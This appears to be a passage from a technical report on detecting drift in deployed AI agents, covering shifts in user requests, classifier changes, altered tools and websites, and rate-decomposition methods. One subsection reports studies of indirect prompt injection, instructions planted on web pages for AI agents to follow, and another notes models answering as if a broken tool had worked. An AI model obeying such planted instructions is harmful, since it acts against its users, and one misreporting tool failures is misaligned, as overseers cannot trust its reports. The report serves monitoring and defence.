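More recent data on agents come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each session as one of nine kinds of work. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined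 share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%.

The mix of work changed so much in seven months that an error rate measured in October would have been a poor forecast of April's, even if the agent had performed each kind of work as well as before.

Anthropic checked the labels against telemetry, such as whether a session added or deleted any lines of code. The telemetry showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports the broad distinction between coding and other work, but it is weaker evidence for the fall in fixing code, because fixing old code and writing new code both change lines.

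The fall could have several causes. People outside software may have joined, since management, sales and legal were the fastest-growing occupations outside software in the sample. Existing users may have moved on to other work. Or newer models may have written code that needed less fixing, in which case a system change would have caused the user drift. Comparing the same accounts at the start and the end would help separate new users from old users with new habits.

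OpenAI's data also suggest that not all users of Codex, its agent for coding and other work, are technical. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) uses automated classifiers to study individual users, organisations and OpenAI's staff. OpenAI reports that the number of individual users who are not developers has risen 137-fold since August 2025. That number may have been very small to begin with, so the increase is weak evidence about the overall mix of users. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) gives a more informative figure. It reports that "knowledge workers" made up about 20% of more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, and that their number was growing over three times as fast as that of developers.

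OpenAI's 20% is a share of users and Anthropic's percentages are shares of sessions, so the two are hard to compare. Sessions are the more useful unit for monitoring. OpenAI's figure gives a user who sends one task a week the same weight as one who sends a hundred, even though the first contributes far less to the agent's failures.

Chatbot use has broadened in a similar way. Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025), in *It's About Time*, analysed summaries of 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. TechRadar's *AI chatbots are now integrated 'into the full texture of human life'* reports that people mostly used Copilot for technical and productivity work in early 2025 but were asking it more questions about society, culture and history by September. Questions about education dipped over the summer, so some of the difference between January and September may be seasonal.

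### What requests do not reveal

All these methods rely on what people ask for, but the same request can serve different purposes. An honest tenant and someone laundering money can both ask the travel assistant to send 800 euros to a named account. If launderers who write the same way replace some of the tenants, the mix of intents changes while the mix of requests stays the same, so comparing requests can't detect the change, however large the sample. The developer would need other evidence, such as complaints from banks or records of who receives the payments. Practitioners in NIST's workshops also named limited understanding of user intent as an obstacle to monitoring.

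Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio cannot establish a user's intentions, and that people can hide misuse by spreading it over several requests to different models or by giving a false purpose. Patterns across accounts can still reveal some disguised misuse. In one case, Clio grouped many conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found coordinated abuse and removed the accounts. A fraudster with a single account and an ordinary-looking request would leave no such pattern.

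Changes in rare uses are also hard to detect, because Clio drops small groups to protect privacy and Anthropic merges some groups that are too small to report alone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum group size. The outside research groups each worked with about 250,000 conversations. In a sample of that size, a use that accounts for one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times, which is below that minimum. If the use tripled, it would appear about 75 times and could be reported as its own group. The developer might then mistake it for a new use.

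Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. Testers it had invited to look for privacy leaks were able to link one group to a popular open-source project, though not to any person. Higher minimums would protect privacy better but make rare uses harder to see, and some of those may be the most dangerous.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it therefore removes the minimums and the final privacy check, links results to individual accounts, and allows only a small number of authorised staff to see them. Tamkin and colleagues still do not consider Clio suitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations. A random sample may also miss that case.

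### When the classifier changes

Developers replace the model that labels the requests. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models. A better model will usually label some requests differently, and the resulting jump in a category can look like a change in what users ask for.

Suppose the true share of deposit requests is *p*. The classifier recognises a fraction *t* of them and wrongly labels a fraction *f* of all other requests as deposits. The share that the developer measures is then

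*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*

Let the true share rise from 5% in October to 7% in November. The old classifier has *t* = 0.82 and *f* = 0.02. The new one recognises more deposits but also raises more false alarms, with *t* = 0.93 and *f* = 0.03. These invented numbers give the following measured shares:

| | October's requests | November's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 6.0% | 7.6% |
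| New classifier | 7.5% | 9.3% |

A developer who switches classifiers on November 1 sees the share of requests in one category rise 3.3 percentage points, from 6.0% in October to 9.3% in November. The developer then runs the new classifier on October's requests and gets 7.5%. The old classifier gave 6.0% for the same requests, so the switch accounts for 1.5 points of the rise. The remaining 1.8 points come from a change in the requests.

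Labelling the old requests again makes the two months comparable but does not make either figure correct. According to the formula, a classifier with fixed error rates multiplies every change by *t* − *f*, here 0.9, so the true change of 2 points is measured as 1.8. To correct for this, the developer needs to estimate *t* and *f* from a small random sample that people have labelled by hand.

The check requires the original requests. A developer that has kept only summaries can test a new grouping method but not a new summarising model. A developer with strict deletion rules could keep a small reference set, with users' consent, and relabel it whenever the model or method changes. The set also helps when another company supplies the classifier and may update it without notice, because users cannot have caused a change in the labels of the same text.

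Public conversations are a poor substitute for the developer's own. Some of the questions that the outside researchers tested on WildChat worked well there but, Anthropic reports, produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

The error rates can also change while the classifier stays the same. If landlords start to call a deposit a "holding fee", an old classifier may recognise fewer deposit requests, and their measured share may fall while the true share rises. Error rates also depend on the kind of request. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. If some users switched from asking Claude to write such text to asking it to translate it, the number of flags would fall even if prohibited use did not. Labelling old requests again would not reveal either problem, because those requests contain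 few examples of the new wording or task. The developer therefore has to renew the hand-labelled sample with recent requests from time to time.

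## How can a developer tell that the environment has changed?

The environment is easier to observe than users' intents. An agent's trace records what the agent sent and received with each action, so a developer can compare the results of similar actions in different months. The developer can also check tools and websites directly, without waiting for a user's request that makes the agent use them.

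### Signals in the trace

An *endpoint* is an address where a service answers one kind of call, such as a fare search. When an endpoint or a web page changes, the change may show up in several parts of the trace.

| Signal | Changes it can catch | What it misses, or what else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | A removed endpoint, a new login, a ban on agents | Faulty calls from a new version of the agent |
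| Schema violations | A renamed field, a number that arrives as text | New meanings in an old format |
| Response times | An overloaded service, a new limit on traffic | Larger or more complicated queries |
| Distribution of returned values | New units, new definitions, empty results | Requests for different dates or products |
| Page structure | A redesign, a new pop-up | Changes behind an unchanged page |
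| Retries and steps per task | Obstacles that the agent works round | Harder requests |

A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the fields a tool accepts or returns and their types, such as number or date. A result that breaks its schema is good evidence that the environment has changed, because a user's request can't easily cause it. But the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, makes output schemas optional. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that only 234 of 1,856 MCP tools, about 13%, declared one. For the others, the developer has to work out from past results what a normal one looks like.

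To compare page structure, the developer can strip the words from a page and keep the arrangement of its buttons, fields and links, so that a new fare doesn't count as a change. Changes in page structure are a familiar problem in software testing. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) cites earlier research which found that recorded test scripts for websites usually break because page elements have moved or been renamed in the code, and less often because the site has dropped a function.

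The agent's final answer is a poor substitute for these signals. In the OpenAgent tests, models often answered as if a broken tool had worked, and in those cases only the tool results showed the fault.

Tool errors and schema violations are the easiest signals to collect, but they can miss most of the decline in an agent's performance. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model update the tools on 123 MCP servers in up to five rounds, adding tools, changing parameters and rewriting descriptions while keeping the original functions. The 201 test tasks stayed the same. A judge model scored how well agents fulfilled them on a scale from 1 to 10, and GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.23 to 6.24 after five rounds. For the three strongest models, planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%, but invalid calls did not increase significantly.

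One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The agent originally asked the ticket tool for all trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. After an update, the tool's description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked up the codes, searched only one pair of stations, and scored 5. A mistake like this may not produce an error message, but the developer could have seen the new description before any user asked for a train.

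### Versions and content hashes

A developer can detect a change in a tool's description with a *content hash*, a short string that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a one-letter change almost certainly gives a different one. The developer stores the hash of each tool's description, then fetches the description again at regular intervals and compares its hash with the stored one. A version number also works if the tool's owner remembers to change it. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes an existing safeguard that stores both the version and the hash of each approved tool definition. If the definition changes, someone has to approve the tool again.

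A hash shows that a text has changed but not what changed in it. To find that out, the developer has to compare the old and new texts, which can be a lot of work for a large service. *DeltaMCP* (2026) used the program Oasdiff to compare successive specifications of Microsoft's Azure cloud services and list the changed endpoints, parameters and schemas. The raw list for a single pair of versions could exceed 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, so *DeltaMCP* had to split it by endpoint.

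Even *backward compatible* updates, which leave every old call valid, are worth checking because the same call may do something different afterwards. Kim and Kang found that releases 1.3 and 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server both let an agent create a code repository by giving only its name, but release 1.3 makes the repository public and 1.4 makes it private. Compatible updates can also give an agent more power. A payment tool might gain an optional field for sending the money to a different account. No old call would fail, but the travel assistant could now pay the wrong account. *SchemaCaps* (2026) compared 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 packages of MCP tools and found some compatible updates that widened what an agent could do, though the sample was too small and selective to show how common they are.

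A tool's behavior can change while its description stays the same, so an unchanged hash of the description is weaker evidence than a changed one. Kim and Kang tested two releases of DBHub, a database tool, whose relevant descriptions were identical. In read-only mode, the older release let a call alter the database, and the newer one refused the same call. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) also notes that an accurate description can go stale when the code changes. A developer that runs its own copy of a tool can hash the program as well as the description. With a remote service, the developer can't hash the program and has to rely on what the service returns.

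### The endpoint that switched from percentages to decimals

Amazon uses an agent to handle alarms at the docks where packages leave its fulfilment centres. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, many of which ask whether a measurement has crossed a threshold. It used to write new code for each question. In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a fixed tool for each decision point in advance. Each tool fetches the data and returns "true", "false" or "no data", along with the measured value and the threshold.

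One endpoint began returning decimals instead of percentages, so 75 became 0.75. Nothing raised an error, because the endpoint still returned a valid number. With a hypothetical threshold of 60, the tool's result would have changed from true to false. Neither of the system's two safeguards covered this case. A tool returns "no data" only when a measurement is missing, and the agent goes back to writing its own code only when a tool is unavailable or fails.

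The logs record the tool's version, inputs and outputs for every call. A second agent reviews these records in batches, and it detected the change as a shift in the distribution of returned values. A single value of 0.75 could be a real reading of three quarters of one percent, but a long run of values that never exceeds 1 is much harder to explain as readings in percent.

How the values shift also helps to identify the cause. Dividing every value by 100 also divides the median, the 10th percentile and the 90th percentile by 100. A different mix of alarms could raise or lower the typical value, but it would be very unlikely to change every percentile by the same factor. Smaller changes are more ambiguous. If an airline started quoting fares without tax, the travel assistant would record fares perhaps 20% lower, but the same drop could occur because more users wanted cheap flights.

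Kujanpää and colleagues describe two other faults that the fixed tools exposed. One field had a different type in the production data than in the test data. Newly written code had silently adapted to the difference, but the fixed tool raised the same exception each time, which made the fault easy to locate. The other fault was that a data source counted all events so far, while the procedure concerned only events still in progress. The tool passed its tests, but the reviewing agent flagged it because it returned "true" suspiciously often in production.

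Strictly speaking, only the switch to decimals was environment drift. The other two were mismatches between what the tools assumed and what the production data contained, and comparing this month's values with last month's would not have found them.

### How much a changed site hurts

Two experiments gave agents the same tasks on different versions of the same site.

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces modelled on different eras of web design. Version 1 imitates the early web, version 5 is a busy modern site, and version 6 is mostly a clean, minimal design. The versions differ in appearance, in code and sometimes in the steps a task requires, but the underlying data stay the same. Each of the 231 goals appears in all six versions, for a total of 1,386 tasks.

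The table shows the percentage of tasks that one model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, completed without special training. In one setting it received the page as an accessibility tree, the text outline that browsers provide for screen readers, and in the other as a screenshot with labels on the elements it could use.

| Version | Text outline | Labelled screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 4.5 |
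| 3 | 24.6 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 14.2 |
| 6 | 23.9 | 21.0 |

The same model on the same tasks was far more sensitive to the interface when it worked from images. Ishmam and Marino suggest this is because the pages' appearance changed more than their code. People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version, so none of the interfaces made the tasks unreasonably hard.

Training on a single version made agents more fragile. A smaller text model, Qwen-3 4B, was trained on successful examples from version 1 and then completed 23.0% of the tasks there. Its score fell steadily on versions 2 to 5, to 19.1%, 16.5%, 15.2% and 9.7%. Without any training, it scored 18.8% on version 5, so after a large enough redesign the training lowered its score. When the model was trained on versions 1 to 5 together, it scored 29.7% on version 6, which was not in its training data, compared with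 23.0% untrained.

These are small open models with low scores to begin with, and versions 1 and 5 are decades apart in web design. So the experiment is better evidence about which agents are fragile than about how much a typical redesign would lower a commercial agent's score.

SkillShift-Bench separates kinds of change more carefully. It tests agents that save what they have learned as reusable skills. Its 355 tasks run on real web systems, namely GitLab for software projects, Magento for online shops and WordPress for publishing. Chen and colleagues kept each task's goal, objects (such as a particular product or page), required functions and test for success the same across versions. They also checked by hand that each task could be solved in every condition.

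An agent first learns its skills on one version of a system, then attempts the tasks on that version and on another version or visual theme of the same system. Chen and colleagues tested two further changes on each version or theme. One alters the layout and the page code, and the other adds pop-ups that block the agent until it deals with them. The table averages the results of four methods for learning skills.

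| Further change | Success, original version (%) | Success, other version (%) | Steps, original version | Steps, other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 35.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Altered layout and page code | 41.1 | 29.4 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Blocking pop-ups | 22.0 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 11.9 |

Pop-ups reduced the success rate the most, cutting it by more than half on the original version. Moving to another version lowered it by about 11 percentage points, and altering the layout lowered it by about 5. Chen and colleagues chose how obstructive to make the pop-ups and how much of the layout to alter, so a milder pop-up or a more drastic redesign could change this order.

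Retries and extra steps can reveal some changes in the environment but miss others. Pop-ups on the original version added about four steps per task, a 50% increase that a developer would probably notice. Moving to another version removed almost a quarter of the successes but added only about one step, so a developer who watched only the number of steps could easily overlook such a harmful redesign.

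Calls to saved skills also failed more often, at a rate of 9.8% with no further change, 16.7% with an altered layout and 27.6% with pop-ups. This failure rate seems a more direct signal, but Chen and colleagues warn that it is unstable when agents rarely use their skills. Two of the methods called a skill less than once every five tasks on average, so a few failures could change their rates substantially.

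### Text written to influence agents

Some changes to websites add instructions aimed at AI systems, like those used in prompt injection. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang provide the best measurement of how common these are in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for thousands of typical phrases. They then reviewed the matches by hand to exclude pages such as articles about the problem.

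A search of 1.2 billion web addresses found 12,075 confirmed instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages. These pages made up about eight in a million and belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts searched. The true number is probably higher, because the search used a list of phrases and would miss unusual wording. Many of the instructions aren't attacks on users. Site operators had placed about four fifths of them, often to keep AI companies from reusing content or to detect bots. Attempts to obtain private data were very rare.

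It is harder to establish whether such instructions are becoming more common. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the same pages and found the instructions in 65.8% of copies from a year earlier and 93.1% of copies from three months earlier. This increase doesn't establish growth, because the method starts with pages that had instructions in October 2025 and leaves out any that had removed them by then. When the researchers revisited the instructions that had been part of a page's ordinary content in January 2026, about a third were gone.

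Repeating the same search on successive crawls avoids this problem. *AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) did this and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most were crude, and some seemed to be experiments or pranks. The post gives no absolute numbers and covers only three months, so it is fairly weak evidence of a lasting trend. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified instructions of this kind on 58,036 pages that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The search was mainly among pages that a filter had already flagged, so the number does not show how often agents encounter such pages.

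An agent's exposure to hostile text depends heavily on which sites it visits. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates on sites ranked below 100,000. Rates were relatively high on shopping and job sites and relatively low on air travel sites. So if the travel assistant's users switch from airline sites to little-known rental sites, it may encounter more hostile text even though no site has changed.

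### New sites or changed sites?

The same problem affects almost every signal in the trace, because new kinds of request take the agent to new sites, and some sites are slower, stricter or worse built than others.

Suppose calls to airline sites fail 2% of the time and calls to small rental sites fail 12% of the time. In October, 90% of the assistant's calls go to airlines and 10% to rental sites, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. In November, every site works as it did before, but the share of calls to rental sites rises to 30%, so the overall rate becomes 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%. A developer who treated the overall rate as a measure of environment drift would wrongly start looking for a broken website.

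Comparing each endpoint with itself over time removes most of this effect. The developer compares October's calls to one airline's fare search with November's, and does the same separately for every other endpoint with enough traffic in both months. In the example, the rates would be 2% for the airlines and 12% for the rental sites in both months. If one airline's rate had jumped from 2% to 20% while the others stayed level, the most likely cause would be a change in that airline's site.

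An endpoint's responses can also change because users send it different requests. Before a holiday, for example, more users search for dates on which every flight is full, so the fare search returns more empty results. It therefore helps to compare calls with similar inputs from the same version of the agent, such as searches for the same route made equally far in advance.

Endpoints can also disappear from the comparison. If a site begins to refuse agents, the assistant may stop visiting it, and by the next month there may be too few calls to compare. The results would then omit the worst changes. The developer can avoid this by testing a fixed list of endpoints on a schedule, which also keeps users' requests from affecting the results.

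Liu and colleagues did this on a large scale, testing the remote MCP servers of 1,869 projects on the hosting platform Smithery every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Changes in what users wanted could not have caused the fall, because the tests did not depend on users. Liu and colleagues attribute it mainly to updates that introduced software conflicts. The fall probably overstates the risk for the travel assistant. Anyone can publish a server on such a platform, and more than a quarter of these were already failing in the first week, whereas an airline has stronger reasons to keep its fare search running.

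A test that only checks whether an endpoint responds would also have missed Amazon's switch to decimals. To catch a change like that, the developer has to send a query with a known answer, such as a request for a measurement from a past date, and check the value returned. Probe tasks apply the same kind of check to a whole task instead of a single call.

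## Can ordinary logs show which change caused a rise in failures?

Ordinary logs, which record real use without any extra tests, can show how much of a rise in failures is associated with a change in what users ask for. On their own, they can't establish that the rest came from the environment.

When the travel assistant's users turned from airlines to small rental sites, its tool error rate rose from 3% to 5% although every site worked as before. The same arithmetic applies to harmful errors. Suppose the developer sorts the assistant's tasks into bookings and payments and gets these invented figures:

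| | Share of tasks, month 1 | Harmful errors, month 1 | Share of tasks, month 2 | Harmful errors, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 80% | 1% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Payments | 20% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| All tasks | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 4.1% |

Payments fail more often than bookings, and their share of the tasks has doubled. But both kinds of task also fail more often than before, so the shift to payments can't explain the whole rise of 2.3 percentage points in the failure rate.

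### Mix effect and rate effect

The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for each kind of task, weighted by how common each kind is. In month 1, it is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%.

The *mix effect* is the part of a change in the overall rate that comes from a different mix of tasks. The *rate effect* is the part that comes from different rates within each kind of task. To measure them, the developer works out what the overall rate would have been if only one of the two had changed:

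- With month 2's mix and month 1's rates, it would have been 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%. The mix alone adds 0.8 points.
- With month 1's mix and month 2's rates, it would have been 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.8%. The rates alone add 1.0 point.

These add up to 1.8 points. The other 0.5 is an interaction. The additional payments came in a month when payments failed more often, so they added more failures than they would have in month 1.

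Let *w*ₖ be the share of task kind *k* in month 1 and *r*ₖ its error rate, with a prime for month 2. The change in the overall rate is then

Σₖ (*w*′ₖ − *w*ₖ) *r*ₖ + Σₖ *w*ₖ (*r*′ₖ − *r*ₖ) + Σₖ (*w*′ₖ − *w*ₖ)(*r*′ₖ − *r*ₖ)

The three sums are the mix effect, the rate effect and the interaction. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955, for questions such as how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their ages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe both this version and another of hers, which has no interaction term because it uses the average of the two months as weights:

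Σₖ (*w*′ₖ − *w*ₖ) (*r*ₖ + *r*′ₖ)/2 + Σₖ (*w*ₖ + *w*′ₖ)/2 × (*r*′ₖ − *r*ₖ)

For the travel assistant, the formula gives a mix effect of 1.05 points and a rate effect of 1.25, which are averages over the two possible orders of change. Changing the mix first gives a mix effect of 0.8 and a rate effect of 1.5, while changing the rates first gives 1.3 and 1.0. *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a US Census Bureau manual for demographers, also leaves out interactions, on the grounds that this makes the results easier to interpret.

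The averaged figures are convenient for a summary but less useful for deciding what to repair. If the developer could restore month 1's failure rates while users kept asking for month 2's tasks, the overall rate would fall by 1.5 points, from 4.1% to 2.6%. Restoring month 1's mix of tasks instead would lower it by 1.3 points. The two reductions add up to more than the whole rise because either change alone would remove the interaction.

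The formula also shows that payments contribute 0.9 points of the 1.25-point rate effect and bookings 0.35, so a developer who can investigate only one should probably start with payments.

Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the calculation requires only the shares and rates, not the individual records. A developer that deletes traces early to protect privacy can still do the calculation. But the developer can't later divide the old totals into finer categories, and the result can depend heavily on how fine the categories are.

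### The same figures with no change in the environment

A rate effect of 1.25 points looks like evidence that something has gone wrong with the payment sites. But suppose that some payments are small and others large, that some bookings are simple and others complex, and that each kind has the same error rate in both months:

| | Harmful errors, both months | Share of tasks, month 1 | Share of tasks, month 2 |
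|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bookings | 0.5% | 60% | 30% |
| Complex bookings | 2.5% | 20% | 30% |
| Small payments | 2% | 15% | 20% |
| Large payments | 14% | 5% | 20% |

Between month 1 and month 2, the split between simple and complex bookings moved from 75/25 to 50/50, as did the split between small and large payments. The error rate for payments therefore rose from 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 14% = 5% to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 14% = 8%. The same calculation for bookings gives a rise from 1% to 1.5%.

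These numbers reproduce every figure in the first table, although no kind of task has become riskier. With four categories, the mix effect is the full 2.3 points and the rate effect is zero. Perhaps the holidays are near, and users want trips with more stops and flats that require bigger deposits. A developer who sorts tasks into only two categories could wrongly suspect a broken checkout page and spend weeks looking for it.

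A rate effect is therefore evidence of environment drift only if the categories capture everything about the request that affects failure and the developer has ruled out changes to the system.

A rise in every category at once doesn't prove that there was a real change in rates. Both of the original categories rose in the example, because one holiday season can make bookings and payments harder at the same time. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, relied partly on a rise across categories. They found that the share of Claude conversations in which users delegated a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Because the shift appeared across a wide range of occupational categories, they concluded that it came from a change in how people interacted with Claude, not from a new mix of tasks. The breadth of the shift makes a simple move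 from one occupation's tasks to another's unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a change within the categories, such as the arrival of more experienced users in all of them. Appel and colleagues themselves mention a changed user base as a possible explanation.

Hidden categories can also conceal environment drift. Suppose a redesigned checkout page doubles the error rate for small payments from 2% to 4%. The error rate for large payments stays at 14%, but their share of all payments falls from 25% to 10%. The overall error rate is then 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%, the same as before. A developer who looks only at the overall rate will find no rate effect, even though most people making payments now face twice the risk.

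Adding more categories doesn't steadily reduce the part of a change in the failure rate that the mix leaves unexplained. An earlier version of *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) quotes Kitagawa's warning about this. In regression analysis, each added variable explains more of the variation in an outcome, but a difference between two rates doesn't behave this way. Dividing payments by size removes a rate effect in the holiday example and uncovers one in the checkout example. So a small rate effect doesn't show that a developer's categories are complete.

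It helps to look for details of the request that both affect failure and have become more or less common. The Census Bureau's manual notes that race may help predict who is poor, but a change in a country's racial composition may explain little of the change in its poverty rate from one year to the next. In the same way, the size of a payment predicts harmful errors well, but it can't explain a rise in them if large payments are still a quarter of all payments.

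The categories must also describe the request, not what happened to the agent afterwards. Suppose the developer sorts payments by whether the checkout page had preselected the wrong card. If a redesign makes that error more common, the agent's error rate within each category can stay the same, and the calculation will count environment drift as a mix effect. Sorting tasks by the number of retries or error messages causes the same problem.

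System changes have to be ruled out separately, because no way of dividing up the requests will reveal them. For example, if the developer began in the middle of month 2 to let the assistant make larger payments without confirmation, error rates could rise in every category of payment. Where there is enough traffic, the simplest precaution is to compare only tasks that the same version of the agent carried out.

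Anthropic did something similar in its June Economic Index report, but compared two products instead of two months. It rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5, and found that the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and office work. Roughly a third of the difference came from the mix of outputs, such as apps, reports or blog posts, and the rest came from greater delegation within the same type of output. One possible reason was that 54% of the Claude Code sessions, but only 10% of the other conversations, used Opus, Anthropic's more capable model. Anthropic therefore also compared conversations that used the same model, and found that with Sonnet the average was still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code.

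Given that comparison, the choice of model probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the tasks may still have differed. The median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or office work and a single prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic considers the underlying requests similar, but if people who use Claude Code tend to arrive with a more detailed plan, some of the apparent rate effect is a mix effect within blog posts.

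### Comparing only the requests that both months share

Machine-learning researchers have extended this approach to inputs too detailed to sort into a short list of categories. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which separates the effect of a change in the inputs from the effect of a change in the relation between input and outcome.

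It starts from a difficulty that Kitagawa's formula shares. Suppose some users ask for cruises in month 2, and nobody did in month 1. Month 1 has no error rate for cruises, so the developer can't calculate how much that rate has changed. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two rates only where the inputs of both months overlap. For this, they define a shared distribution that gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both months:

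*s*(*x*) ∝ *p*₁(*x*) *p*₂(*x*) / (*p*₁(*x*) + *p*₂(*x*))

Here *p*₁(*x*) and *p*₂(*x*) are the frequencies of input *x* in months 1 and 2, and ∝ means "proportional to". An input missing from either month gets a weight of zero.

Let *R*₁(*x*) and *R*₂(*x*) be the average loss for input *x* in each month. For the assistant, the loss is 1 for a harmful error and 0 otherwise. Let M₁, M₂ and Mₛ stand for averages over month 1's inputs, month 2's inputs and the shared distribution. The change in the overall rate, M₂[*R*₂(*x*)] − M₁[*R*₁(*x*)], is then the sum of these parts:

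| Part | Formula | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Mₛ[*R*₁(*x*)] − M₁[*R*₁(*x*)] | Hard inputs that already occurred in month 1 have become more common |
| Changed relation | Mₛ[*R*₂(*x*) − *R*₁(*x*)] | The same inputs now lead to more failures |
| Newer inputs | M₂[*R*₂(*x*)] − Mₛ[*R*₂(*x*)] | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in month 1 |

With bookings and payments as the only inputs, the shared distribution is 72% bookings and 28% payments. Its error rate is 2.12% at month 1's rates and 3.32% at month 2's. The 2.3-point rise splits into 0.32 points for familiar inputs, 1.20 for the changed relation and 0.78 for newer inputs. The two input parts total 1.10 points, close to Kitagawa's mix effect of 1.05. With the four finer categories, the changed relation would again contribute nothing.

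When inputs have many details, nobody can list all the frequencies, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to estimate which month an input came from. If both months have the same number of inputs, each month 1 input gets a weight equal to the estimated probability that it came from month 2, and each month 2 input gets a weight equal to the estimated probability that it came from month 1. Inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to their own month therefore count for little in the comparison.

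One DISDE experiment tests a hidden-category problem with real data. The researchers trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, deliberately leaving out education. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. DISDE attributed 0.78 points of the drop to familiar inputs, 6.29 to a changed relation between inputs and employment, and 1.35 to newer inputs, with standard errors of roughly one point or less.

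Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. Someone who didn't know this would conclude that people with the same characteristics have different chances of having a job in the two states. That is true for the characteristics in the data, but the omission created the difference. When they trained a new model on West Virginia's data with education included, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. DISDE had correctly measured the change in the relation between characteristics and employment, which gave them a reason to look for a missing variable, but it couldn't distinguish a missing variable from a real difference between the states.

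In a different experiment, the training and test inputs hardly overlapped because Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on people of all ages. DISDE assigned 17.21 points of the lost accuracy to newer inputs and almost none to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. This was correct, because they had altered only the ages in the training data.

The answer would be less certain for the travel assistant's cruise bookings. DISDE uses only month 2's error rates to calculate how much of the rise in failures came from newer inputs. If cruise companies began to block AI agents on the first day of month 2, DISDE would still attribute the failed cruise bookings to new requests. The logs contain no evidence of how the same requests would have gone in month 1.

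### Dividing the rise among more than two causes

A rate effect can combine environment drift with a system change, so a developer may want to divide a rise among three or more causes. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) do this in *Why did the Model Fail?* using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Each player's share is the average amount it adds to the result across every order in which the players could join.

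In their version, the players are the parts of the data-generating process that may have changed. With two players, the Shapley calculation is the same as Kitagawa's averaging of the two orders, so the Shapley values for the travel assistant are 1.05 for the mix and 1.25 for the rates. With three players, there are six orders to average.

The method works as follows:

1. The analyst draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph determines how to split the joint distribution into separate factors.
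2. For each combination of factors, the program estimates how well the model would have performed if only those factors had changed. It does this by giving the old data new weights, so that cases that are more likely under the changed factors count for more.
3. The program averages the contribution of each factor over all orders.

Zhang and colleagues show why the graph is necessary with a model that predicts *y* as φ*x*, where φ is a fixed number. In one world, *y* causes *x*, and the average of *y* moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In another, *x* causes *y*, and the average of *x* moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In both, the mean squared error changes by

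(1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²)

The change is the same size in both worlds, but all of it should be attributed to whatever determines *y* in the first and to whatever determines *x* in the second. Zhang and colleagues add that ordinary data generally can't show which variables cause which. The analyst has to know this from another source.

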